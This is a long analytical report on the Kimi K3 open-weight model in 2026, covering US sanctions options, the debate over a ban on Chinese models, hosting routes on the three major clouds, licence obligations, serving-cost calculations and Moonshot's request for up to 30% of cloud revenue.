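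The Treasury could base sanctions on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It lets the president block the property of foreign companies that knowingly engage in significant theft of American trade secrets. Moonshot could argue that answers Anthropic sells to any paying customer are not secret. The government would have a stronger case over Claude's internal reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep from users. Anthropic says Chinese labs used tricks to extract it.

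### What each list would do to a hosting deal

Suppose Amazon signs an agreement with Moonshot, runs K3 on its own chips and promises Moonshot 30% of the revenue. If customers spend $100 on K3 tokens, Amazon owes Moonshot $30. What happens next depends on which list Moonshot is on.

**If Commerce puts Moonshot on the Entity List**, the listing would still allow Amazon to sign a contract with Moonshot, use its products and pay the $30. The list restricts what companies send to Moonshot. Under the Export Administration Regulations, anyone supplying a listed company with American goods, software or technology that the regulations cover needs a licence, and Commerce often applies a presumption of refusal. The restriction can extend to ordinary servers and office software as well as advanced chips.

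A blacklist entry would still hinder a close partnership. If Amazon's engineers wrote unpublished code to make K3 run faster on Amazon's chips, they would probably need a licence to share it with Moonshot. Amazon could send Moonshot a monthly statement of sales, since that would not normally count as technology. Moonshot also uses AWS data centres to serve its own customers, and Amazon's lawyers would have to check which software and technical help that service involves. Some companies would stop dealing with Moonshot altogether to avoid the trouble.

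Commerce added Zhipu, another Chinese developer, to the Entity List in January 2025, and fourteen months later Amazon put Zhipu's GLM 5 on its Bedrock service. SiliconANGLE overlooked Zhipu's listing when it thought sanctions would be the first time Washington had targeted Chinese model developers directly. Amazon's decision shows that an American cloud company will host a listed developer's model, but not that one will pay the developer.

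**If the Treasury puts Moonshot on its sanctions list**, Amazon cannot pay it the $30. American companies and individuals may not provide money, goods or services to a listed company, or receive them from it, unless the Treasury grants a licence or an exemption applies. Amazon would have to put the money it already owed into a blocked account, where Moonshot would still own it but could not withdraw it. Amazon could not avoid this by paying a foreign subsidiary of Moonshot, because the sanctions also cover any company in which listed parties own half or more. The Treasury sometimes gives companies a few weeks to wind down their business with a newly listed party.

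The two lists would affect the stages of a deal as follows.

| Stage of the deal | Entity List | Treasury sanctions list |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the published weights | Generally allowed | Disputed |
| Signing an agreement with Moonshot | Generally allowed | Forbidden without a licence |
| Selling access to K3 | Generally allowed | Hard to do lawfully |
| Paying Moonshot a share | Generally allowed | Blocked |
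| Sending Moonshot unpublished software or technology | Usually needs a licence | Forbidden without a licence |

Sanctions would also cut Moonshot off from American investors. Stan reported that the company was then trying to close a funding round at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Losing those investors could have mattered more to Moonshot than any income from the cloud deals.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

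Neither list could remove copies of K3 that people had already downloaded. The Entity List governs what goes to Moonshot, so it has almost no bearing on copies of a model that came from the company. The export regulations also generally exclude technology and software that are freely available on the internet.

It is harder to say whether Treasury sanctions could restrict downloads of K3. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials". Before the weights came out, Peter Harrell argued from this provision that a download may be exempt. But the Treasury's sanctions rules have generally not exempted unfinished material or many related services. Even if the exemption covered K3 as published, it might not cover a contract for early access to the next Kimi model or for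 help from Moonshot's engineers.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court decision about cryptocurrency, gives some further support to people who hold copies of K3. The court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain unchangeable programs that were part of the service Tornado Cash. It reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own or control them. Moonshot likewise cannot alter or switch off a copy of K3 on someone else's machine. But the company claims copyright in K3 and attaches conditions to its use, so the Treasury could argue that it still has an interest in every copy.

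The K3 licence requires the three clouds to have an agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially, and sanctions would forbid them to sign one. A cloud company that proceeded without one would risk a copyright claim, although Moonshot would have trouble collecting damages while under sanctions. An insurer running K3 only for its own staff would be in a better position because the licence lets it do so without an agreement or a payment, though its lawyers might still tell it to stop.

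### The debate over a ban

Sanctions on Moonshot would have left DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models on the clouds, but the ban that Axios reported on 20 July would have covered open models from every Chinese developer, whether or not the developer had stolen anything. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, wrote that supporters of the ban were citing cybersecurity. The proposal revived an earlier effort, which K3's launch had made more urgent.

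The administration seemed undecided. Officials distanced themselves from the Axios report within a day or so, according to SiliconANGLE. Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models and opposed theft, and Kratsios similarly distinguished acceptable distillation from covert distillation. Both positions fit action against particular companies better than a ban on every Chinese model. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that President Trump was meanwhile under pressure to respond to the success of Chinese models that many companies preferred to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

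Price was a large part of the disagreement. The insurer with 10,000 letters a day would pay $210 for K3 at list price and $400 for the same number of tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol, although K3 tends to use more tokens for the same task. A ban would stop American companies from using the cheaper model while their competitors abroad still could. Critics cited by Uko thought a ban would hold back innovation and encourage monopolies.

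Nvidia chief Jensen Huang called open models like Kimi "excellent" and objected that shutting China out would push it to build a complete set of its own technology, Stan reported. Zhipu already had a data centre that used only Chinese chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest here, because every company that runs an open-weight model needs chips, but that does not make the argument wrong. More than a hundred technology companies and start-ups, including Nvidia, signed an appeal to the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to *望海观潮丨三大漏洞，拆穿美方指控中国大模型“非法蒸馏”谎言* (2026), a post by China's state broadcaster CCTV (央视).

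The case for restrictions was also economic. Dean Ball argued that open-weight models reduce the return companies can earn on the most advanced models, and called them a "decelerationist" force, National Business Daily reported. American developers spend heavily on training and recover the money by selling tokens. If customers can get nearly the same quality for much less, investors may put less money into the next model. But a cheap American open-weight model would have the same effect, so the argument does not by itself justify singling out Chinese ones. The accusations of theft are a stronger reason to do so, but they would need to be true of each developer the ban covered.

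Enforcement was the most practical difficulty. The government could tell Microsoft, Amazon and Google to remove Chinese models from their catalogues and easily check that they had. In 2024 it had used a Commerce Department power over technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. But Kaspersky's customers depended on the company for updates, whereas a company with a copy of K3 can keep using it without Moonshot. Uko thought downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. A week after the Axios report, K3's weights were public and several companies were already selling access to the model.

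## Late July and August 2026: how K3 could already be used on the three clouds

Customers of Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Azure could all use K3 by about 30 July 2026, nearly four weeks before Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with the three companies. Google and AWS had published instructions for running K3 on rented machines, and Microsoft was selling access to a copy run by Fireworks AI, another American company.

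### Google Cloud and AWS: the customer runs the model

Google supported K3 from 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. Google Cloud described three ways to run it. The simplest was one-click deployment from Model Garden. The customer picked K3, and Google's template set up the machines and software and provided an address where the customer's programs could send requests. Customers who wanted more control could follow tested recipes for Google's AI machines or use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

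On the Kubernetes route, the customer downloads K3's files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and copies them into its own storage on Google Cloud. The customer then starts a program that splits the model across 16 Nvidia B200 chips in two machines.

By 30 July, AWS had published its own guide to running K3, which the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE reposted as *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*. The guide covers two services. SageMaker HyperPod manages a group of machines, and downloads and starts K3 with little work from the customer. Amazon EKS, Amazon's version of Kubernetes, leaves more of the work to the customer's engineers. Both methods use a p6-b300.48xlarge server, which has eight Nvidia B300 chips. Customers have to reserve it in advance. K3 "can barely fit" on eight such chips, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post by the vLLM project, whose free software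 AWS's guide uses to run the model.

On 12 August K3 was missing from both Bedrock and JumpStart, SageMaker's catalogue of ready-made models, according to the technical reference *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026). Customers could not import K3 into Bedrock themselves either, because Bedrock accepts only a fixed list of model architectures, and K3's was not on it.

### Microsoft: Fireworks runs the model

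From about 30 July, Azure customers could buy K3 by the token on Foundry without renting any machines. TechNode reported that Microsoft handled purchasing, user accounts and billing, while Fireworks supplied the computing power and the software that ran the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, lists Fireworks as the publisher and calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product".

This would have been convenient for the insurer with 10,000 claim letters a day. K3 would appear on its Azure bill, and Fireworks AI says that pay-as-you-go use counts toward any amount a customer has committed to spend with Microsoft. But the letters would leave Microsoft's systems, and Microsoft's usual commitments about where it processes data would not apply. Fireworks says it does not store prompts or answers from open models unless a customer agrees. Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers'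 data in the EU also did not cover the service.

Microsoft had managed earlier Kimi models itself, but at the end of July it offered K3 only through Fireworks. It may have done so to get around K3's stricter licence. However, the lack of a direct version is weak evidence of a licensing problem, because Microsoft tells Foundry customers that they can often try new open models through Fireworks before Azure offers them directly.

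### Who needed an agreement with Moonshot

The K3 licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. None of the three clouds states on its K3 pages who needs this agreement. The last two rows of the table are therefore an interpretation of the licence, and neither Moonshot nor the clouds have confirmed this reading.

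| | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure through Fireworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 27 July | By 30 July | About 30 July |
| Who runs K3 | The customer | The customer | Fireworks |
| What the customer pays for | Google's machines | Amazon's machines | Tokens, billed by Microsoft |
| Likely licensee | The customer | The customer | Fireworks |
| Who probably needs an agreement | A customer over the threshold that sells access to models; possibly Google, for one-click deployment | A customer over the threshold that sells access to models | Fireworks |

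Moonshot AI defines the licensee as any person "obtaining a copy" of the software. On the AWS and Kubernetes routes, the files go from Hugging Face to machines or storage that the customer controls, so the customer is the natural licensee. An insurer could probably offer policyholders a K3 chatbot for questions about claims without an agreement, since that is a product for end users. This assumes that no company in the insurer's group sells access to models.

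Google and Amazon probably do not need an agreement with Moonshot just to publish instructions and rent out machines, and the licence exempts any internal testing they did to write the instructions. Whether one-click deployment requires an agreement is less clear. If Google keeps its own copy of the weights and installs it for paying customers, Moonshot could argue that Google is using K3 commercially. Google told customers on the Kubernetes route to check that they complied with the licence, which suggests it sees them as responsible for compliance. It also thanked Moonshot for "close collaboration and partnership", but this does not show that the two had signed an agreement under the licence.

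On the Azure route, Fireworks sells access to a model it runs, which the licence calls Model as a Service. It almost certainly earns more than $20 million a year, so it should have an agreement with Moonshot, but its launch post, *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, does not mention one. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans, lists Fireworks among the hosts that model developers typically brief before a release and that share revenue with those developers, though Umans was describing such programmes as an outsider. If Umans is right about Fireworks and K3, Moonshot was already earning money from Azure customers before anyone reported its talks with Microsoft.

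Microsoft's own position is less clear. The licence's exception for relaying requests is not enough on its own to free Microsoft from needing an agreement, because Microsoft also runs and sells many other models. A better argument is that Microsoft may not be using K3 at all, since Fireworks holds the weights. Another is that the licence exempts use through Fireworks if Moonshot has certified Fireworks as an inference partner.

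Other American hosts said more about whether they had a deal with Moonshot. Together AI (2026) announced a partnership with Moonshot on 29 July that covered K3 and all of Moonshot's future open models. It told customers who trained Kimi models further that they could remove the on-screen credit to Kimi, so its contract apparently gives it rights beyond the public licence. Umans said it had no deal with Moonshot and paid it nothing, but began selling K3 on the day of release. The public licence allows this if Umans and its affiliates earn no more than $20 million a year.

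### When renting a server costs less than buying tokens

The eight-chip server in AWS's guide cost about $112 an hour to reserve in August. The Miami Herald reported a rate of $14.04 per chip per hour from July, and AWS had scheduled its next price change for October, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Without a reservation, the listed price was $142.42 an hour.

For the insurer, the comparison with buying tokens rests on these assumptions:

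- Each letter uses 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which cost 2.1 cents at Moonshot's list price.
- One server runs all day, with no second server in case it fails.
- None of the input qualifies for the lower price on text the system has recently processed.
- Engineers, storage and network traffic cost nothing.

The break-even point is then:

$14.04 × 8 chips × 24 hours = $2,696 a day

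$2,696 ÷ $0.021 per letter = about 128,000 letters a day

That is about 385 million tokens a day. At its 10,000 letters a day, the insurer would pay nearly 13 times as much for the server as for tokens. If it added a second server as a backup, it would need about 257,000 letters a day to break even.

The break-even point depends heavily on the rental price. Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* (2026) listed a rate of $61.52 an hour in May for customers who committed to three years, which would lower the break-even point to about 70,000 letters a day. Without a reservation, it would be about 163,000.

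Token prices on Azure may have been 10% higher than Moonshot's. *Microsoft Enables Kimi K3 Deployment on Microsoft Foundry via Fireworks AI*, from the anonymous site 0dev, lists $3.30 per million input tokens and $16.50 per million output tokens. If these prices are correct, the break-even point against Azure was about 117,000 letters a day.

A server also has to be fast enough to reach the break-even point. Kummer's *It's Time to Deploy* describes tests in which a security company ran K3 on eight rented B300 chips, the same number and type as in the AWS server. At full load, the chips could read 21,500 input tokens a second or write 5,240 output tokens a second. If the AWS server divided its time between reading and writing at those speeds, it could process about 304,000 of the insurer's letters a day and would break even at 42% of that capacity.

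Umans' measurements are much less favourable to renting. Its test requests each had about 8,200 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and its system could not reuse any earlier work. Under heavy load, eight B300 chips generated 907 output tokens a second. An hour of that work would cost $129 at Moonshot's token prices, slightly more than the $112 server. At the lighter load that Umans considered safe for this setup, the chips generated 552 output tokens a second. An hour of that work would cost only $79 at Moonshot's prices, so renting the AWS server would be more expensive even if it never sat idle.

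The machines in Google's Kubernetes instructions might do even worse. Umans got only 368 output tokens a second from 16 B200 chips at the lighter load. But Google recommended newer systems with faster connections between chips.

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a far lower cost of $0.10 per million tokens. It counts input and output tokens together on programming tasks and assumes that a chip costs $2.26 an hour, less than a sixth of AWS's reserved rate. The same work would cost about $0.64 per million tokens at AWS's rate. Moonshot charged $0.30 per million tokens for input it had recently processed, so a programming tool that kept sending the same files might still cost less to run by buying tokens from Moonshot than by renting chips.

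The insurer could spend less by renting a server for less than a day. Kummer's company paid the hosting company Modal $56.79 an hour for its chips, billed by the second. At the speeds Kummer measured, the insurer could save up its letters and process all 10,000 in about 47 minutes each night. This would cost $45, plus about $20 to load the model, compared with $210 for tokens. On AWS the shortest reservation was a full day. Fireworks offered half-price processing at off-peak times on its own service, so the insurer could get some of this saving without renting a server.

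Running K3 also takes skill, which the calculation leaves out. Kummer's team asked K3 to find warning signs in company filings. It found 42% of the known ones with a plain setup and 61% with Moonshot's recommended settings. The main cause of the gap was a missing setting. Without it, the software made K3 start its final answer before it could reason, and no error message appeared. AWS's guide includes the setting, but an insurer that wrote its own instructions could easily have missed it and blamed the model.

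### No K3 service run by the clouds themselves

As of mid-August, Amazon sold Kimi K2.5 by the token but not K3. Under Google's July instructions, customers also had to run K3 on rented machines, and Azure customers depended on Fireworks. An insurer with 10,000 letters a day therefore had to either pay for far more computing power than it needed or send its letters to a company other than its cloud provider.

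Who ran K3 also affected what Moonshot could earn. An insurer that ran K3 for its own staff on AWS would pay Amazon $2,696 a day for the server and owe Moonshot nothing. If Amazon ran K3 itself and sold the tokens, it would need Moonshot's agreement, and Moonshot could ask for part of the revenue.

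## 26 August 2026: the talks and the demand for up to 30% of revenue

Moonshot was negotiating agreements to let Microsoft, Amazon and Google host K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from "K3-related services" on their clouds, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026), published on 26 August. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks, whom it did not name because the talks were private. They said the talks were at an early stage and might not lead to an agreement. The three cloud companies declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

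Reuters had reported the figure earlier in August in another story, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*. That story cited two people who said Moonshot required its partners to share revenue, and one of them put the share at up to 30%. That person may also have been one of the three sources for the later story, so the two stories may not be independent. Still, Moonshot probably asked for about this much.

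There is less evidence about the state of the negotiations. Only one of the three sources listed the unresolved issues, which included revenue sharing, data access and the auditing of token use. If that person was right, the cloud companies had not agreed to any percentage, and 30% was the most Moonshot hoped to get.

### Why Moonshot wanted a deal

Large companies often buy AI models through a cloud provider they already use. An insurer with an AWS contract, for example, can use a model on Bedrock and pay for it through its existing bill. Buying directly from a start-up in Beijing would require a new contract and a long security review. Reuters described the major clouds as the main route to business customers for a developer like Moonshot.

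Moonshot's own way of reaching such customers was much slower. Caixin Global (2026) reported that on 10 September it launched a partner programme with Kingsoft Cloud, Chinasoft International and three other Chinese technology companies. Engineers from Moonshot and its partners would work in joint teams at each customer's site. Listing K3 in the Bedrock catalogue would make it available to all of Amazon's business customers without Moonshot having to send engineers.

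Hosting K3 on the clouds would also help with the chip shortage that made Moonshot stop selling new subscriptions in July. Suppose running K3 costs 60 cents for every dollar of sales. If Moonshot sells $100 of tokens itself, it keeps $40 after paying for the chips. If Amazon sells the $100 and pays a 30% share, Moonshot gets $30 and needs no chips. Moonshot earns $10 less when a customer switches to Amazon, but it can use the freed chips to serve somebody else.

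The planned Hong Kong listing gave Moonshot another reason to look for revenue. Fortune's article on K3's launch cited Moonshot's financial adviser as saying that annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million. The company's $20 billion valuation was about 100 times that, and the $50 billion it was reportedly seeking in July was about 250 times. If the three clouds together sold $700 million of K3 tokens a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $210 million and roughly double its recurring revenue. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) presented K3's licence as part of a wider move by Chinese developers toward sustainable revenue.

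Moonshot's overseas revenue had already passed its domestic revenue after K2.5, so the clouds would mainly give it larger customers abroad and income with almost no running costs. The Next Web instead argued that the clouds would change how investors see Moonshot, because a business selling only to Chinese customers has less room to grow.

### Why the clouds were willing to talk

American companies were starting to spend more on open models, many of them Chinese. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, tracks what its customers pay for AI. In July 2026, 6.1% of those that spent money on AI paid for a platform that runs open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). The figure does not separate Chinese models from American ones, and Ramp's customers may not be typical.

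Some well-known companies had built products on Chinese models:

- Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of K3. Harvey said Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.
- Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, work it had previously given to Claude.
- The delivery company DoorDash was using Kimi K2.6 for what its technology chief called "lower-level work", according to Fortune.

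Developers were also downloading Chinese models in large numbers. Alibaba's Qwen models had reached about 3 billion downloads, according to Fortune (2026), which drew on a Hugging Face report. Google's open models had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million. However, downloads are a poor measure of business because one engineer can download a model many times and never use it in a product.

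None of this had yet hurt the leading American developers. In July the share of businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's share rose slightly to 39.7%. But Anthropic's most expensive model, Fable 5, accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from the company and 11.4% of the money they spent on them. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, argued that businesses will not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough, Nolan reported. K3 costs less than a third as much as Fable, so it could appeal to those businesses.

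If a cloud company didn't host K3, its customers could buy it elsewhere. Amazon would keep an insurer that switched from Claude to K3 within Bedrock, but if the insurer switched to K3 on Together AI instead, Amazon would lose the sale and perhaps some of the insurer's other business. The risk was smaller for Microsoft because Azure customers could already buy K3 through Fireworks.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also had reasons to hesitate. They resell Anthropic's models, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $269 billion on computing from the three companies. Amazon and Google had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Promoting K3 would help a cheaper rival to one of their largest customers, and the White House had accused that rival of copying Anthropic's model.

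### What a 30% share would cost a host

Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud company sells $100 of K3 tokens and spends $60 on chips, electricity and staff to produce them. Without a revenue share, it keeps $40. With a 30% share, it pays Moonshot $30 and keeps $10, so its profit falls by 75%.

At a 30% share for Moonshot, the host breaks even when serving costs reach 70% of revenue. If a $100 sale costs more than $70 to serve, the host loses money while Moonshot still collects $30.

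To keep as much from each token as before, the host would have to raise its price. It keeps 70 cents of each dollar, so the new price has to satisfy:

new price × 0.70 = old price

new price = old price ÷ 0.70 = about 1.43 × old price

At $142.86, Moonshot gets $42.86 and the host gets its original $100. After paying the $60, the host still keeps $40. The 43% increase is larger than Moonshot's 30% share because Moonshot also takes 30% of the increase.

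Moonshot asked for "up to" 30%, so the share could be lower. The figures below show the results at lower rates, with the same $100 of sales and $60 of costs.

| Moonshot's share | Moonshot gets | Host keeps | Price at which the host would still keep $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $40 | $100 |
| 10% | $10 | $30 | $111 |
| 20% | $20 | $20 | $125 |
| 30% | $30 | $10 | $143 |

The two sides could share profit instead of revenue. Moonshot would then get 30% of the $40 profit, or $12, and the host would keep $28. This would protect the host if its costs rose, but Moonshot would have to trust the host's account of its costs as well as its sales.

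### The same sum at K3's prices

At the list prices in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained*, the insurer with 10,000 claim letters a day pays $210 for its 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. A 30% share of that is $63. If serving costs are again 60% of revenue, or $126, the host keeps $84 a day before paying the share and $21 after.

To keep its $84, the host would have to charge the insurer $300 a day, or about $4.29 per million input tokens and $21.43 per million output tokens. That would be hard while Moonshot and most of the early hosts Willison checked sold the same tokens for $210. A cloud company can probably charge a little more for security and convenience, but not 43% more. A 10% premium would recover only $14.70 of the $63.

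Competition from American models also limits what a host can charge for K3. At $300 a day, K3 would still look cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol at $400, but it uses more tokens per task. Running the Intelligence Index on K3 cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a 43% price increase would wipe out the saving. The host would therefore have to pay most of the revenue share out of its own profit.

Whether it could afford to depends on what K3 costs to run. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* gives a cost of $2.26 an hour for a B300 chip owned by a large cloud company, or about $18 an hour for eight. In Umans' tests, eight chips produced K3 tokens worth $129 an hour under heavy load and $79 under lighter load. The chips would therefore cost 14% to 23% of revenue, far below the assumed 60%. A company that rents the same eight chips from AWS at the reserved rate of $112 an hour would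 spend about 87% of its revenue on them under heavy load and more than it earns under lighter load.

| Host | Serving cost per $100 of sales | Left without a share | Left after a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumed example | $60 | $40 | $10 |
| Cloud that owns its chips, heavy load | $14 | $86 | $56 |
| Cloud that owns its chips, lighter load | $23 | $77 | $47 |
| Host that rents from AWS, heavy load | $87 | $13 | −$17 |
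| Host that rents from AWS, lighter load | $142 | −$42 | −$72 |

These figures cover only the chips and the cost of running them, not engineers, sales staff or customer support, and they assume the chips are always busy. If the chips sat idle half the time, a cloud that owned them would spend $28 to $46 per $100 of sales. A smaller host can also rent chips for less than AWS charges. At the $56.79 an hour that Kummer's company paid Modal, the cost under heavy load would be $44 per $100 of sales, leaving the host $26 after it paid Moonshot.

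Programming work could be cheaper to serve because most of the input is cached, so the host can reuse earlier work. For this kind of work, SemiAnalysis measured a cost of $0.14 to $0.30 per million tokens on B300 chips and $0.036 to $0.065 on the newer GB300 systems. If 95% of the tokens are cached input at $0.30 per million, 4% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens would sell for about 56 cents at list price. The cost would then be 25% to 54% of revenue on B300 chips and 6% to 12% on GB300 systems. On older H200 chips, SemiAnalysis put the cost at $4.85 per million tokens, almost nine times their list price, though that test had only about one user at a time.

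DeepSeek's results also suggest that 60% is too high. Its API business had a gross margin of 82.9%, according to figures from The Information that Nolan reported, so direct costs took about 17 cents of each dollar of revenue. DeepSeek charges much less per token than Moonshot, but its models are also cheaper to run.

So the three clouds could probably pay 30% and still make money on K3, but they could also rent out the chips. Amazon could rent an eight-chip server to another customer for $112 an hour. If it used the server to run K3 at Umans' heavy-load speed, it would collect $129 an hour and keep $90 after paying Moonshot, which is less than the rent. At the faster speeds that Kummer measured, the insurer's kind of work would bring in about $266 an hour, and Amazon would keep $186. At least while other customers were willing to rent every server, a 30% share would be worth paying only if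 Amazon's engineers could make K3 run fast.

### What counts as revenue

Reuters did not define "K3-related services". The term could cover only the tokens that a cloud company sells, or it could also include the machines that customers rent to run K3 themselves. Under the broader meaning, an insurer renting AWS's eight-chip server for $2,696 a day would generate up to $809 a day for Moonshot, even though K3's licence lets the insurer use the model internally for free. The cloud companies would have little reason to accept that, because they could already rent out machines for K3 without paying Moonshot.

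Even for tokens, the revenue depends on how the customer pays. The table shows the insurer's 30 million tokens for one day under six payment arrangements.

| How the insurer pays | Amount paid | 30% of that |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $210.00 | $63.00 |
| 20% discount for a large customer | $168.00 | $50.40 |
| Half-price overnight processing | $105.00 | $31.50 |
| Three quarters of the input is cached | $169.50 | $50.85 |
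| K3 as part of a bundle | $157.50 | $47.25 |
| Promotional credits cover the whole bill | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Cloud companies commonly give large customers discounts, often as a single discount on the whole bill rather than on a particular product. The overnight price is also realistic. Doubleword, a hosting company, charged $3 and $15 per million tokens for immediate answers but $1.50 and $7.50 for answers within 24 hours.

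Caching affects the host's revenue because new input costs ten times as much as cached input. If every letter comes with the same 1,500 tokens of instructions, the host can process the instructions once and charge the cached price for them afterwards. Its costs fall along with its revenue. But a host could charge the insurer the full price and report the tokens to Moonshot as cached. To detect this, Moonshot would need to see what the insurer paid as well as the number of tokens.

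In the bundle, the cloud company sells K3 tokens listed at $210 and other software listed at $190 together for $300. The table divides the $300 in proportion to the list prices. The cloud company might prefer to treat K3 as a low-value extra to the software, which would reduce what it owes.

Credits can cause the largest disagreement. Cloud companies give them to start-ups and new customers to attract business. If the agreement counts only cash, Moonshot gets nothing for 30 million tokens. If it counts the list price, the host owes Moonshot $63 for a day when it received no money and still had to pay for the chips.

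Moonshot could avoid most of these disputes by charging a fixed fee per token. A fee set at 30% of list price would be $0.90 per million new input tokens, $0.09 per million cached input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Moonshot would receive $63 for the insurer's tokens whatever the insurer paid, as long as none of the input was cached. The host would bear the full cost of any discount, so it would probably ask for a lower rate.

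### Checking the token count

With managed hosting, the cloud company counts the tokens for which it owes Moonshot money. Undercounting would save the company money, and Moonshot has no count of its own to compare. The Next Web called the issue "more delicate than it sounds" for this reason.

Moonshot could not work out from outside how many tokens K3 wrote. SemiAnalysis notes that K3 always reasons before it answers. The host counts this reasoning as output, and its length varies from one request to the next. Even if Moonshot knew that an insurer sent 10,000 letters a day to K3, it could not tell whether K3 wrote 5 million tokens or 15 million in reply. Moonshot publishes the program that divides text into tokens, so anyone can recount the tokens in a given text, but Moonshot would need the text to do this.

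To check a payment without seeing any prompts or answers, Moonshot would need regular records of:

- new input, cached input and output tokens, separately for each version of K3 and each price
- what customers paid after discounts and refunds, and how much of it they paid with credits
- free trials and failed requests
- use of modified versions of K3, including ones that a customer has renamed
- the cloud company's own use of K3 in products it sells

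These totals would come from the same system that calculates the payment, so Moonshot would also need a way to test them. An independent accountant could compare the totals with the cloud company's billing records and a sample of customers' invoices. Moonshot could also open an ordinary customer account, buy a known number of tokens and check whether they appeared in the next statement. This would work only if the records were detailed enough to identify a single account.

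Deliberate undercounting is probably a small risk with companies of this size. If AWS sold $100 million of K3 tokens in a year and hid 5% of them, it would save $1.5 million at a 30% share. Amazon would gain very little and would risk a lawsuit and its reputation with every other developer on Bedrock. The two sides would more likely disagree over what the agreement covers, such as whether a request that fails halfway through counts as a sale.

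### Data access as a bargaining point

Reuters did not explain what "data access" meant in the talks. Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026) took it to mean how Moonshot would access data. The Next Web asked how much of customers' prompts and K3's answers Moonshot could see, and thought this issue was the most likely to decide the talks. Both were interpreting the same few words from one source. The phrase could also refer to the sales records Moonshot would need for an audit.

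Prompts and answers would be valuable to Moonshot because they show what customers use a model for and where it fails, and a developer can train the next version on them. Moonshot receives them when it sells K3 through its own API, but not when Amazon hosts the model.

The clouds had little room to compromise on sharing customer data with Moonshot, because many Bedrock customers would refuse to use K3 without AWS's promise to keep their data from the developer, particularly given the security concerns about Chinese models. Moonshot could more realistically ask for information that does not identify anyone, such as how many tokens customers in each industry use or how often K3 fails to complete a task. It might accept a lower share of revenue in exchange, because the information would help it improve K3 and decide which customers to pursue.

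### How the demand compares with other deals

The Next Web wrote that a 30% share for the developer reverses the usual arrangement, in which the platform takes a cut and the developer keeps the rest. Cloud marketplaces work in the usual way. Microsoft and Google lowered their standard marketplace fee from 20% to 3% in 2021, and Amazon charges similar rates for most software that sellers run themselves. Moonshot already sold Kimi on Amazon's marketplace. If it sold K3 there with a 3% fee and the assumed $60 of serving costs, it would keep $37 from $100 of sales, compared with $30 if Amazon ran K3 and paid a 30% share. But Moonshot would have to supply the chips, and customers would have to send it their data.

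Hosting is different because the cloud company pays for the chips and uses the developer's model to make the product, so the developer's share is more like a royalty. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was an American precedent. Until April 2026, Microsoft paid OpenAI part of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's models on Azure. It stopped these payments when it gave up its exclusive right to sell the models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

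Since then, payments have gone only from OpenAI to Microsoft. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* says that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total limit. Briefs gives the rate as 20%, and Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives the limit as $38 billion. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that limit on $190 billion of revenue.

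Microsoft's terms with OpenAI are a weak guide to a fair price for K3, because Microsoft spent billions of dollars on its stake in OpenAI and had made no such investment in Moonshot. It also has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Microsoft could still tell Moonshot that it has no reason to pay 30% for K3 when it sells OpenAI's stronger models without paying a share of the revenue.

Anthropic's sales through the three clouds are a closer comparison, but published accounts of those deals don't give the percentages. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through the clouds as revenue and records the clouds' portion as an expense. Moonshot would probably count only the share it received, because the cloud company would run K3 and set the price. At a 30% share, a $100 sale would then add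 $100 to Anthropic's revenue but only $30 to Moonshot's, and investors comparing the two companies would have to account for the difference.

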